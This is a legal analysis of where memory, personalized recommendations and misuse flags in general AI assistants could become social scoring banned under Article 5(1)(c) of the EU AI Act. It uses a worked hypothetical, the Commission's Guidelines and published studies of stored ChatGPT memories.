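# Where personalization ends and prohibited social scoring begins in general AI assistants

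## What the ban on social scoring says, and which assistant features raise the question

Social scoring means rating people over time on their behaviour or traits and then treating some of them worse because of the rating. Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has banned certain forms of AI-based social scoring since 2 February 2025. The first draft of the Act dates from April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and its drafters had government schemes in mind. General AI assistants are conversational products, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that serve no single purpose. They now personalize their service by keeping information about users, drawing conclusions from it and changing their answers, offers or limits to match. The ban sets one limit on how far this personalization can go.

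Memory, personalized recommendations and misuse flags all raise the question of whether an AI assistant is doing prohibited social scoring. For example, a self-employed decorator in Ghent tells her assistant in March that she is two months behind on the rent, and the assistant stores this in its memory, which carries information from past conversations into later ones. In May she asks for help choosing a laptop, and it recommends a cheap refurbished model that she can pay for in instalments. In June she asks how to get past the lock on a phone. The company's safety software classes the request as suspicious and puts a misuse flag on her account, which marks suspected rule-breaking or danger.

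On these facts, probably none of the three is a forbidden practice. Storing a remark does not yet treat her worse than anyone else, the laptop advice seems to suit her, and flagging a suspicious request can be ordinary safety work. Any of the three could still become part of a forbidden practice, for example if the company used the rent arrears to quote her a higher price than other customers pay, or passed the flag to a letting agency.

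### The wording of Article 5(1)(c)

The article covers AI systems for "the evaluation or classification of natural persons or groups of persons" (natural persons are human beings, not companies) "over a certain period of time". The evaluation or classification must be based on people's "social behaviour" or their "known, inferred or predicted personal or personality characteristics". The article bans these systems where the resulting "social score" leads to certain kinds of "detrimental or unfavourable treatment".

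The main aid to reading this is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the Guidelines for short. In them the Commission, the EU's executive, breaks the ban into three conditions and requires all of them at once:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system evaluates or classifies people over a period of time, from their behaviour or characteristics.
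3. The resulting score leads, or could lead, to a forbidden kind of worse treatment.

Either of two kinds of treatment meets the third condition. The first is worse treatment in a social setting unrelated to the one the data came from, as when a welfare agency estimates fraud risk from people's behaviour on social platforms. The second is worse treatment that is "unjustified or disproportionate" to what the person did, as when a municipality withdraws benefits because someone returned library books late and put rubbish out at the wrong time.

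The article says only "leading to". The Commission added "or could lead" because the ban also covers placing a system on the market, which usually happens before the system has harmed anyone. That is a sensible reading, though a court would not have to accept it. In its Guidelines, the Commission also describes the scoring ban as broad in scope, across public and private life, but wants all the prohibitions read narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines.

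In *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era*, the legal scholar Nathan Genicot argues that the definition of a social score fits practically any AI rating of an individual, so whether a score is prohibited depends only on its use. A credit score that lawfully supports a loan decision could become a prohibited social score if an employer used it to choose staff. The Commission's Guidelines match Genicot's reading on several points, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Genicot shared a draft with the team writing them and some statements from it went directly into the text. The argument from the wording is still a good one. If it holds, an assessor cannot clear or condemn memory, recommendations or misuse flags as types of feature, and has to examine the consequences of each one.

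### Providers and deployers

The ban applies to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional capacity. The company behind a general assistant is usually both, because it sells the assistant and runs the software that determines what happens to accounts. The Act also covers providers outside the EU if they place the system on the EU market.

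The decorator is neither a provider nor a deployer when she asks about laptops for herself, because the Act exempts people from a deployer's duties when their use is purely personal. The European Commission counts as professional any activity that brings a person regular economic benefit, and gives freelancers as an example. If she asked the same assistant to rank applicants for a job in her business, she would be a deployer, and the ban would apply to how she used the ranking. The provider's duties apply in either case.

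Customers can use a general-purpose assistant in ways its provider never planned, but the Commission still applies the prohibitions to such systems. It expects providers to keep off the market any system that is "reasonably likely" to behave, or be directly used, in a prohibited way. It also expects them to build in safeguards against foreseeable misuse and to exclude prohibited uses in their terms. These safeguards need only be feasible and proportionate, and checks for misuse must not become general monitoring of what deployers do.

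### Profiling

Profiling is an older concept from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. It means "any form of automated processing of personal data" that uses the data to evaluate or predict aspects of a person, such as economic situation, health, interests or reliability. A provider that infers from the decorator's messages that she is short of money and open to paying in instalments is very likely profiling her.

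Profiling and social scoring overlap. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a German credit score, which estimated the probability that a person would meet payment commitments, was profiling. Based on that judgment, the European Commission concludes that profiling by an AI system may also be an "evaluation" under the scoring ban. The ban also covers classifying people, by age or sex for example, without judging them, which does not count as profiling. But it applies only to AI, while the GDPR covers automated processing of any sort.

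The GDPR allows profiling within its rules, one of which gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. A feature that falls outside the scoring ban must still comply with data protection, consumer and discrimination law. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, makes this point and adds that the ban is relevant to personalization in current AI products.

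### How the text changed between 2021 and 2024

The Commission's April 2021 proposal was much narrower than the law now in force. *Comments on the European Proposal for the AI Regulation*, by the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, reproduces the proposal's wording.

| | Draft of April 2021 | Final text of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose systems | Those of public authorities, or used on their behalf | Anyone's, public or private |
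| What the system rates | People's "trustworthiness" | People, with no particular quality named |
| Which characteristics count | Known or predicted | Known, inferred or predicted |
| Forbidden treatment | In an unrelated setting, or unjustified or disproportionate | The same two kinds |

Critics objected early to limiting the ban to public authorities. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) saw no logic in the limit, because private firms control deliveries, telecommunications and transport, and losing access to those can hurt a person as badly as losing a state service. They also foresaw a gap in responsibility, with sellers of scoring systems blaming the users and users replying that the score had not decided the outcome. The final text keeps the phrase "leading to" that worried them. The Commission explains in the Guidelines that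 a score need not be the only cause of the treatment, as long as the AI output plays a sufficiently important part.

The EU's data protection authorities also recommended in 2021 that the ban cover companies. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted a negotiating position on 6 December 2022 (European Sources Online) that extended the ban to private actors (Futurium, *Council of EU*). Grady (2023) argued in *Extending AI Act's Ban on Social Scoring to the Private Sector* that the change would hurt consumers, but Parliament also backed the extension in 2023, and the two institutions signed the Act on 13 June 2024. Genicot calls the extension the only major amendment to this part of the proposal.

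This change decides whether the question arises for assistants at all. Under the 2021 wording, the ban would not have applied to the decorator's case, because a private company was running the assistant for its own purposes. Dropping "trustworthiness" also means a company can no longer defend its label by saying that it measures spending habits or technical skill rather than character. The added word "inferred" describes many of the conclusions an assistant draws from conversation, although a court might well have found that "predicted" already covered them.

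### The exception for lawful evaluation

After widening the ban this far, legislators needed to reassure banks, insurers and others who rate people every day. They did so in the last sentence of the EU AI Act's *Recital 31*, which states that the ban should not affect "lawful evaluation practices" carried out "for a specific purpose" in accordance with EU and national law. Recitals are numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law and guide their interpretation, but are not rules themselves.

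The European Commission lists practices that are lawful under certain conditions. Lenders may score customers on income, expenses and other financial circumstances. An insurer may raise a premium when data from the car reveals speeding, if the increase is proportionate to the risk. Two of the examples are close to what assistants do. Online platforms may profile users for safety if they use relevant data and the consequences are not disproportionate to the user's misbehaviour. Targeted advertising is outside the ban if it uses relevant data such as preferences, complies with consumer, data protection and digital services law, and does not involve practices like exploitative differential pricing. The decorator's misuse flag resembles the safety profiling, and her laptop recommendation resembles targeted advertising if it has a commercial side.

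A general assistant can still contain evaluations with a "specific purpose", because the phrase describes the evaluation and not the product. A misuse flag has the obvious purpose of stopping misuse. A store of personal facts that the assistant keeps in order to be generally helpful has a much vaguer purpose. The flag may therefore have the better claim to the exception, even though it looks more like a punishment. Memory will seldom need the exception as long as nobody is worse off because of it.

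Genicot reads the phrase as implying that scores without a specific purpose should be prohibited. That seems too strong, since the article bans a score only if it leads to worse treatment of a forbidden kind. On the Commission's reading, the exception protects a lawful, specific evaluation only if the data comes from a related setting and any worse treatment is justified and proportionate. A practice that meets those terms would not have breached the article anyway, so the exception adds little protection. A company can use the recital as a guide to what legislators wanted to leave alone, but it should not count on the recital to protect a practice that fails the main test.

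### Dates, fines and the standing of the Guidelines

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, including to systems that were already on the market, and the rules on fines took effect on 2 August 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. No authority had announced any action over social scoring when the Future of Privacy Forum published its analysis.

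The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), an amending law of July 2026, added a ban to Article 5 of the AI Act on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material. Social scoring remains on the European Commission's published list of banned practices. The law also postponed the Act's duties for many "high-risk" systems until 2 December 2027. These systems, which include credit scoring, are permitted under strict conditions. Lenders are therefore already subject to the social scoring ban, though the high-risk duties do not yet apply.

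The Guidelines are not binding. Only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and the Commission calls its examples indicative and may amend or withdraw the document. The Guidelines are still influential in practice. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, bases its public account of the prohibitions on them in *Prohibited practices*, and the law firm Paul, Weiss expects authorities and courts to find them persuasive, as it wrote in *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*. A provider that follows them has a reasonable defence to put to a regulator, but a court may disagree.

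### The order of questions

An assessor who looks at an assistant feature can take the legal conditions in a practical order, starting from what the system does:

1. What does the assistant record? For the decorator, that means the rent arrears, the laptop request, the phone request and whatever the software concluded from them.
2. Is any of it a score, that is, a number, ranking or label that an AI system gives her on the basis of behaviour or characteristics? A remembered sentence about rent is a doubtful candidate. A risk level on her account is a much stronger one.
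3. Does anyone treat her worse because of it?
4. Did the data cross from one setting into an unrelated one on the way?
5. Is the treatment justified, and in proportion to what she did?
6. Who else relies on the assessment?

The inquiry under Article 5(1)(c) can stop if the assistant has produced no score, or if nobody is treated worse because of one. Keeping the data in its original setting does not clear the feature, because disproportionate treatment is enough on its own for the ban to apply. If a lender, employer or landlord turns out to be using the assessment, the assessor has to ask again, for that use, whether the data has left its original setting.

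## Recording what the assistant stores, infers and does with it

Assessing the decorator's assistant starts with what it records. The answers to later questions, such as whether a label is a score or whether a penalty is excessive, depend on facts about particular items of information: where each came from, what the software added to it, how long the company keeps it, what it changed and who received it. An assessor can check the statement "The assistant saved a rent debt in March and used it in May to choose a laptop", but "The assistant personalizes its answers" is too vague to judge.

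### How a remark reaches a later answer

A language model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next by itself. It turns input text into output text, so the software around it has to save something from the first conversation and add it to the input of the second. Five steps connect the decorator's remark about her rent in March with the laptop advice in May:

1. Extraction. Software, usually a language model itself, picks out what to keep from her messages.
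2. Storage. It saves the result under her account, as a separate note or as part of a running summary.
3. Retrieval. When she asks about laptops, the software selects the stored information that seems relevant.
4. Insertion. It adds that information to the text that the model receives along with her question.
5. Effect. The model produces an answer, which may differ from the one it would have produced without the addition.

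OpenAI has twice changed how ChatGPT extracts and stores memories. According to OpenAI's June 2026 post *Dreaming*, memory began in April 2024 as a list of notes that the model wrote only during a conversation and in response to strong cues, such as an instruction to remember something. In April 2025 the company added a background process, called dreaming, that compiles memories from past chats without being asked. The June 2026 version builds on dreaming and also revises saved memories, so a note that the user is going to Singapore in July later changes to say that the user went there.

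Revising the memory keeps the advice up to date but makes an assessor's work harder. The decorator's memory page in June may differ from the text that shaped the answer in May, so somebody has to make dated copies.

According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT searches a user's history only when the context is likely to help with an answer. A "Sources" list may appear below the answer, showing the chats, saved memories, files or emails that contributed to it, but OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor. When Claude searches past chats, the search appears as a visible step in the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

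What an assistant inserts into a new chat is harder to see from outside. The software developer Simon Willison noted in 2025 that an older ChatGPT design did not carry the model's own replies into new chats. An assessor needs to know whether a product carries replies over, because if it does, a guess the assistant made about the decorator in March could return in May as though it were a fact.

The effect is the easiest step to test, by asking the assistant the same question with and without memory. In one of the comparisons OpenAI published, a user asked what to buy for an underwater flash. Without memory, the assistant gave a general checklist. With memory, it named a part that fitted the user's own camera and housing. OpenAI chose these examples to present the feature, so they don't show how often memory makes an answer worse. The decorator could ask her laptop question several times on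 each setting, because answers vary from run to run. She could use ChatGPT's unpersonalized temporary chat for the runs without memory. According to Google's March 2026 description, Gemini could redo a personalized answer without personalization.

Memory can also affect an answer before the model starts writing it. ChatGPT may use remembered details, such as a user's location or diet, to word a web search. Suppose the decorator typed "a good laptop for invoices" and the software searched for "cheap refurbished laptop". Her debt would then have affected the advice even if the answer never mentioned money. The record should include the search queries wherever the product displays them.

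### Stated, inferred, predicted, or only inside the model

An assessor should enter four kinds of information separately.

| Kind | The decorator's case | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | She is two months behind on the rent | Her own messages |
| Inferred | She is short of money | Memory entries and the wording of answers |
| Predicted | She will probably accept instalments, or miss one | The company's other systems, which she can seldom see |
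| Internal state only | A pattern in the model that goes with low income | The model's internals, with the provider's help |

An inference is about something that is already the case, and a prediction is about something that has not happened yet. Article 5(1)(c) uses similar words for the characteristics it covers, but their legal meaning is a separate matter. Separating inferences from what the user wrote is useful because an inference can be wrong even when everything the user wrote is true. For example, the decorator might be behind on the rent because she is withholding it from a landlord who will not fix the boiler.

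Providers say openly that their products infer things about users. According to Google Cloud's *Configure personalization and memory*, Gemini Enterprise, a version of Gemini for businesses, infers users' stylistic preferences and location. Inferences can also appear in answers. In one of OpenAI's published examples, ChatGPT tells a traveller who wants strong air conditioning that "your requirement is unusually strict". This goes beyond remembering a preference because it compares the traveller with other people.

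A model can also represent something about a user without writing it anywhere. As it processes a conversation, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers have trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to read users' traits from them. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Yida Chen and colleagues trained probes on artificial conversations with imaginary users of known age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The probes recovered those attributes from the activations of LLaMA-2-Chat, a model whose internals anyone can inspect. This showed only that the activations contained the information, so the researchers also altered them, for example towards higher or lower status, and the model's answers changed accordingly.

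The experiment used artificial conversations and a model that is now old. Outsiders cannot repeat it on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini without access to their internals, so the entry for a commercial assistant will usually be "unknown". Switching memory off does not rule out an internal picture of this sort, because the model can form one from the current conversation alone. Stored facts give it more information to use.

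### Two studies of real ChatGPT memories

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the ChatGPT histories of 80 people recruited on Prolific, a platform for paid study participants. Each had held at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days of active use. They used the GDPR's right of access to obtain their data, then donated it to the study. At the time, ChatGPT saved memories through an internal tool named "bio", and the exports contained a trace of each update. The team collected 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the participants, along with the user message immediately before each one.

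To find out who had initiated the entries, they searched those messages for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget". Only 84 messages, or 4%, contained such a request. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, made the same kind of count on a larger sample in September 2026. Of their 1,057 volunteers from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, 766 had memories, with 7,051 updates in all. The researchers searched for commands in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for misspellings, and found one before 4.64% of the updates.

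Both counts depend on lists of trigger words, so they are less independent than their agreement suggests. The lists miss requests such as "from now on, answer in Dutch" and wrongly count statements such as "note that the kitchen is small". But even if they had missed as many requests as they caught, more than nine in ten entries would still have had no request behind them. This result also qualifies OpenAI's account of the early design. If saved memories did need strong cues, most of those cues were not commands.

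Saving without a command was not secret, since OpenAI's documentation at the time told users that ChatGPT might save useful details "without you needing to ask", as Dash and colleagues acknowledge. Zaman and Hoque therefore overstate this point when they describe a sharp conflict between the company's promise of user control and its practice. The conflict is clearer for sensitive subjects, because OpenAI had also said that it trained ChatGPT not to remember them proactively. Dash and colleagues found special-category data, the GDPR's term for information on health, religion, ethnic origin and similar matters, in 7% of entries, or about 140. Even if all 84 commands had concerned such subjects, about 60 of these entries would have been saved without a command.

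In that study, OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled the entries, and it agreed with the human annotators on the legal categories only 74% of the time. It labelled 28% of entries as containing "personal data", which is probably too low under the GDPR. The law counts any information relating to an identifiable person, and a note about a user on that user's account will nearly always qualify.

The researchers classed 52% of the entries as containing psychological information, a share that overlaps with the others. Most of these entries were less serious than the term suggests. Almost three-quarters recorded a desire, which in the study's scheme includes ordinary preferences and goals. Others were more personal, such as a note that a user feared failure in career decisions. Lasting desires and intentions were much more common than passing emotions.

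The most useful result for separating what a user stated from what the assistant inferred is a five-point scale on which GPT-4o rated how well the user's history supported each memory.

| Rating | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Directly stated, or a paraphrase or summary | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

A request for cheap meals that give more energy led to a memory that the user wanted to improve his energy levels by changing his diet, which was rated an inference on the scale. A request for bands like Nirvana led to the memory "User likes Nirvana", which was rated weakly supported. Some of the unsupported entries may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see. Dash and colleagues put more weight on another figure, that 84% of memories are directly grounded in what users wrote. That figure is based on shared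 words, and the comparison text included earlier memories, so an old mistake could count as support for a new one. The scale is better evidence, and nearly a quarter of entries were rated an inference or weaker on it.

Saved notes can also make a temporary state look lasting. Zaman and Hoque give examples, with personal details altered, in which a question about a current health complaint became a note of a persistent cough, and a remark about living conditions became a note that the user "has had their electricity disconnected". A note of the decorator's arrears could likewise remain on her account after she has paid.

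Their health figures need more caution. They report health disclosures in 41% of memory entries, yet they gave 82% of entries the lowest risk score, which their scale reserves for texts without personal health data. By that scale, at most 18% of entries could contain any, so 18% is the safer figure. It may still be too high, because they instructed the labelling model to treat any symptom as the user's own unless the user had said otherwise.

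Volunteers' exports leave out much that an assessor needs. They come only from people willing and able to export and share their chats, and Dash and colleagues further limited their sample to regular users, nearly all in the United States and Europe. Chats that volunteers had already deleted are presumably missing. More importantly, the exports show what ChatGPT stored, but not which entries the software later retrieved or what effect they had. They also don't cover any separate company systems for safety, advertising or pricing. No one can tell from these data whether memory led to worse treatment for anybody.

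Both studies also describe the older list of saved notes. It is uncertain what a system that draws on the whole chat history might collect, but Dash and colleagues made a rough estimate. They trained or prompted open models to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking, then applied two of these models to every message instead of only those that had triggered a memory. The share of entries with sensitive information rose modestly, from 28% to between 32% and 35%, but the number of entries was far greater.

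### What users can see, change and delete now

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each changed their memory features in 2026. The table draws on the companies' own pages, dated between March and October, and on press reports from November about Gemini.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assistant draws on | Past chats, saved notes, instructions, files, connected apps | Topics that it saves during chats, and searches of past chats on paid plans | Past chats, instructions, connected Google apps |
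| What the user can view | A summary, and the sources of some answers | A list of all topics, with the full text of each | A memory summary, since November |
| Deleting a chat | Does not delete a saved note from it | Does not delete memories from it | Does not remove the same fact from a connected app |
| Leaving no new memory | Temporary chat | Incognito chat | Temporary chat |

For an assessor, the main difference between what OpenAI and Anthropic show users is completeness. OpenAI says that its summary is high-level and may omit details. Its option "Don't mention this again" reduces references to a subject but deletes nothing, so an assistant that has stopped mentioning the rent may still store the information. Anthropic says that users can see everything Claude remembers, topic by topic.

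Google's summary is newer. *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* (Ellis, 2026) says users can check exactly what Gemini knows. That is a stronger promise than OpenAI makes for its similar page, and it is worth testing. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the feature officially supports adults in the United States with a paid plan, but that it also worked in a browser on a free account elsewhere.

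The user's country also matters to the record because an assistant's features can vary by country. According to Google's *Personal Intelligence*, Gemini's link to a user's Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube data was not available in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland or Nigeria in July 2026, so a description of the American product could misstate what Gemini does for a user in Ghent.

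Claude has the most explicit rule on sensitive subjects. By default it does not save topics such as health, religion, politics or ethnicity. Users can allow it to, and Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a gluten allergy that Claude would then take into account in recipes. Claude does not save some items even on request, including government identity numbers, criminal history and immigration status. Neither list mentions debts, so Claude could save the decorator's arrears without asking unless Anthropic counts them among "other similar areas". Zaman and Hoque describe Claude's memory as resting mainly on material that users manage themselves, but according to Anthropic's current help page, Claude "saves on its own".

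Deletion takes several steps in all three products. To delete a fact from ChatGPT, a user has to remove the saved memory, the chat, and any file or connected app that contains it, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. In its March description, Google told users to delete the chats and disconnect the app, because Gemini could otherwise find the fact again in whichever remained. Even with activity storage off, Google keeps conversations for up to 72 hours.

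Even when memory is off, OpenAI still uses context for limited safety and security purposes in "rare, high-risk situations", which it treats as separate from personalization. An assessor should record these uses, and any resulting misuse flags, on their own.

Data exports made both studies possible, but Zaman and Hoque report that, to the best of their knowledge, ChatGPT's current export does not contain memory entries. Anthropic says its exports include all memory data, but Zaman and Hoque found no comparable memory field for Claude. Screenshots of the memory page are a sensible precaution with any product.

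### A filled-in record

Keeping a separate record for each item of information and each use prevents the facts about them from being mixed up. The record below covers the assistant's use of the decorator's remark about her rent to give her shopping advice. The company, the dates and the test results are invented.

| Field | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Her statement on 9 March that she was two months behind on the rent | Chat history |
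| Stored text | "User is behind on rent and prefers cheap products" | Screenshot of the memory page, 2 June |
| Inference | "Prefers cheap products", which she never said | Comparison of the stored text with the chat |
| Prediction | None visible; the advice may assume that she would accept credit | Question to the company, no reply yet |
| Storage time | From 9 March with no end date; up to 30 days in logs after deletion | Help page |
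| Use | Laptop advice on 12 May; in later tests, instalments came up in 7 of 10 answers with memory and 1 of 10 without | 20 test runs on 2 June |
| Recipients | The company, and a search engine that received the words "refurbished laptop instalments"; no seller or lender known | Search queries visible in the chat |

The evidence column separates guesses from findings. "No seller or lender known" means only that nobody has found one, which is all the decorator can establish from her own screen. Under the GDPR's right of access, she can ask the company who has received her data, how long it will keep the data and where it obtained any that did not come from her. Until it replies, the assessor should record the prediction and the recipients as unresolved. The tests also leave a gap, because the company may have revised the stored text between 12 May and 2 June, and only its logs could show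 what the model received on the day.

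## Deciding whether the result is a score

The decorator's record now holds what she said, what the software concluded and perhaps a risk level. The ban on social scoring applies only if one of these counts as a score. The AI Act does not define "social score", so in practice the definition comes from paragraphs 151 to 159 of the European Commission's Guidelines.

A score may be a number (such as a value between 0 and 1), a ranking or a label. The European Commission gives these only as examples, so other forms are possible. A company that replaces 0.9 with "high risk" is still producing a score. In one of the Commission's cases of forbidden scoring, a tax authority sorts parents it suspects of benefit fraud into categories such as "deliberate intent/gross negligence".

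### Evaluation and classification

The ban covers classifying people as well as evaluating them, and only an evaluation has to contain a judgement about the person.

The European Commission took this distinction from the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), GDPR guidance from what was then the EU's advisory body on data protection. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that under the first draft, sorting people by age, sex or height could be profiling even if nobody predicted anything from it. A practitioner quoted in IAPP's *Did the WP29 misinterpret the GDPR on automated decision making* objected that treating all demographic segmentation as profiling would "catch a huge number of activities". Under the final text of February 2018, whether sorting counts as profiling depends on its purpose, so a business that groups its customers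 by age to get an overview, and concludes nothing about any individual, is not profiling them.

Article 5(1)(c) allows no such exception, because it covers classification as well as evaluation. If the same business uses AI to sort people, it is classifying them, and its defence has to be that nobody is worse off as a result.

An assessor therefore does not need to decide which of the two words fits. When the Dutch data protection authority asked for views on the ban, Amnesty International and two other rights organisations wrote that the difference seems to have no consequence under the article (Amnesty International, 2025).

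### Over a certain period of time

This phrase could describe the data, so that a rating counts if it draws on months of behaviour. It could also describe the rating itself, so that a rating counts if it stays on someone's account for months.

The European Commission requires data that spans a period, which it says should exclude a one-time rating from "a very specific individual context". In its example, cameras and motion sensors in a refugee camp collect data over time, and a system uses the data to judge which migrants may try to abscond. The Article 29 Working Party made a similar distinction for profiling, using speeding fines as its example. A fine based only on speed camera evidence need not involve profiling, but it does if the authority monitors someone's driving over time and sets the amount accordingly.

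Neither the Act nor the Commission sets a minimum length of time, and the amount of data is a poor substitute for one. *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) reports that a system could personalize effectively for new users after only a few interactions. Those interactions could take place within ten minutes or over a year.

If a safety filter blocks an answer to the decorator's question about the phone lock and stores nothing, it has made a one-time assessment. If it marks her account and the company judges her July messages more strictly as a result, the assessment extends beyond that moment.

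The European Commission wants assessors to look at all the circumstances, so that nobody uses this condition to get around the ban. It doesn't describe any specific workaround, but an assistant would make several easy. A company could delete each day's messages and keep a running total, so that every update uses only one day's data and a number that reflects all the earlier days. It could also save no rating and calculate a new one from the whole chat history whenever it needs one. In both cases, the rating would still be based on months of data.

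A third, harder case is a label that the company gives the decorator once, from a single message, and keeps for three years. The data does not span a period, so the label might fall outside the Commission's wording. But it fits the article's own phrase, classifying people "over a certain period of time", fairly well, so it is safer to treat the label as meeting the time requirement.

### Behaviour and characteristics

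The European Commission reads "social behaviour" broadly, to include actions and habits in private and commercial life. Its examples range from volunteering to obeying traffic rules. They also include paying debts, which covers the decorator's rent arrears, and behaviour "when using certain services". The latter covers her question about the lock, even though typing a question to a machine alone hardly sounds social.

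The Commission adds that the term usually covers data points from multiple sources, so a provider that holds only its own chats could argue that the term does not apply. This argument is not strong, because "usually" allows exceptions and a single chat history can cover a user's finances, health and work.

The list of personal characteristics is even longer and includes sex, ethnicity, health, income, reliability and type of car. Three of its entries (personal preferences, interests and level of debt) describe much of what assistants remember. The European Commission thinks "personality characteristics" means roughly the same, but may also imply a profile of someone as a personality. The judgement behind such a profile can come from an AI system, other people or the person concerned, so a user could supply it by saying "I'm hopeless with money". Amnesty International would also count stand-ins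 for protected characteristics, such as a postcode that indicates ethnicity.

These characteristics may be known, inferred or predicted. The European Commission gives each word its own meaning:

- Known characteristics rest on information that someone has given the system and that is, in most cases, verifiable. The decorator's arrears are known in this sense, even though the company has never seen her lease.
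- Inferred characteristics are conclusions from other information, usually drawn by an AI system.
- Predicted characteristics are estimates from patterns, with less than 100% accuracy.

In the legal sense, a prediction need not be about the future. A guess from the decorator's writing style that she is in her thirties would qualify. Since a language model's inferences are rarely certain, the inferred and predicted categories overlap, but this makes no difference here because known, inferred and predicted characteristics all count. Amnesty International reads the wording as a deliberate attempt to describe characteristics as broadly as possible. The distinction between the categories matters more once somebody acts on a score, because the Commission accepts that the type of data can affect how accurate and fair the scoring is, especially when outsiders cannot check it.

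### Five outputs of an assistant

Suppose the decorator's account produced the five outputs below. The details are invented.

| Output | Form | What it draws on | Is it a score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Prefers short answers" | Note in words | A personal preference | Doubtful |
| "Anxious about money" | Note in words | Economic situation, personality | Probably, but open to dispute |
| "Budget electronics", a hidden advertising category | Label from a fixed list | Interests | Yes |
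| Misuse risk of 0.82 | Number | Behaviour when using the service | Yes, once it describes her account |
| Unwritten inference that she is short of money | Nothing visible | Economic situation | Open to dispute |

The advertising category is the easiest to classify as a score. The Article 29 Working Party used nearly the same case, a data broker that places people in segments according to their interests, as an example of profiling. The category can be a score even though the decorator cannot see it, because nothing in the article requires the person to know about the score. The European Commission lists lawful targeted advertising among its examples of "legitimate scoring practices", so it evidently regards such advertising as scoring and permits it on other grounds.

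The misuse risk is clearly a score in form, but it is less clear what the number describes. A filter that gives one message 0.82 has rated the message, whereas the article is about classifying people. Once the software adds up the ratings for each account, or carries the highest one forward, the number describes the account's owner.

Amnesty International's example of a social score is a risk score that an organisation uses to detect rule-breaking without a concrete suspicion against the individual. The decorator's flag began with a specific request, so it doesn't match that example. But the article contains no exception for concrete suspicion. Suspicion helps a company justify what it does with a score, but doesn't affect whether the result is a score.

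### Notes written in words

The note "anxious about money" has no number or rank, and nobody chose it from a fixed set of options. It could still be called a score because it labels her in words. It describes her economic situation, which is on the European Commission's list, and adds a judgement about her temperament. The lack of fixed options matters less than it once did, because a language model can read sentences. A company that asks its model to pick out every user who worries about money gets much the same group as a company with a database column for it.

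The opposing case is that a free-text note is not a score. Numbers, rankings and category labels place people on a shared measure, so one person can be ranked above or below another or put in a different group. A free-text note describes one person and may have no counterpart in anyone else's account. The European Commission also writes of a system that evaluates people "and assigns them scores", which suggests that assigning a score is a separate step from evaluating. Elsewhere it describes AI social scoring as a "probabilistic value" and a prognosis, and a note that records a mood is neither.

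The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that evaluate a person's creditworthiness "or establish their credit score". The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines on that list treat these as distinct uses. If an assessment and a score differ there, they may differ in Article 5 too. Also, if every descriptive sentence were a label, any help desk that used AI to summarise its correspondence would be running a scoring system.

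The argument from the high-risk list is weaker than it looks. Article 5(1)(c) refers to "the social score" without mentioning a score earlier, so the phrase can only refer back to the evaluation or classification. The Dutch regulator read it this way in its call for views, assuming in one question that a social score is the result of an evaluation or classification. On that reading, the result needs no particular format.

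The help desk example is more troubling, but it is a reason to limit which notes count, not to exclude them all. A workable limit is to count a note only if it places the person in a group that others could also belong to and software can act on it. "Anxious about money" meets both conditions. "Her landlord will not fix the boiler" reports an event and puts her in no obvious group. "Two months behind on the rent" falls between the two. It repeats what she said, but a system that turned it into "in debt" would have classified her.

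"Prefers short answers" also strictly meets both conditions. But if she had set the same preference in the settings menu, few people would call that a classification of her. The preference is closer to an instruction about the product, so the right entry in the record is "doubtful".

### Inferences that nobody writes down

Suppose the assistant saves no note about money. The decorator mentions her landlord, and the model infers that she is short of cash and recommends the refurbished laptop. That inference exists, if at all, only as a pattern in the model's calculations while it generates the answer.

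The argument against calling the result a score is that without a stable output attached to a person, there is nothing to compare, pass on, correct or delete, and no "social score" that could lead to anything. A shop assistant who notices a customer's worn coat and points to the sale rack has formed an impression, but few people would say that the shop keeps scores. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) also describes inference as central to personalization, so if each inference were a score, nearly every personalized answer would involve one.

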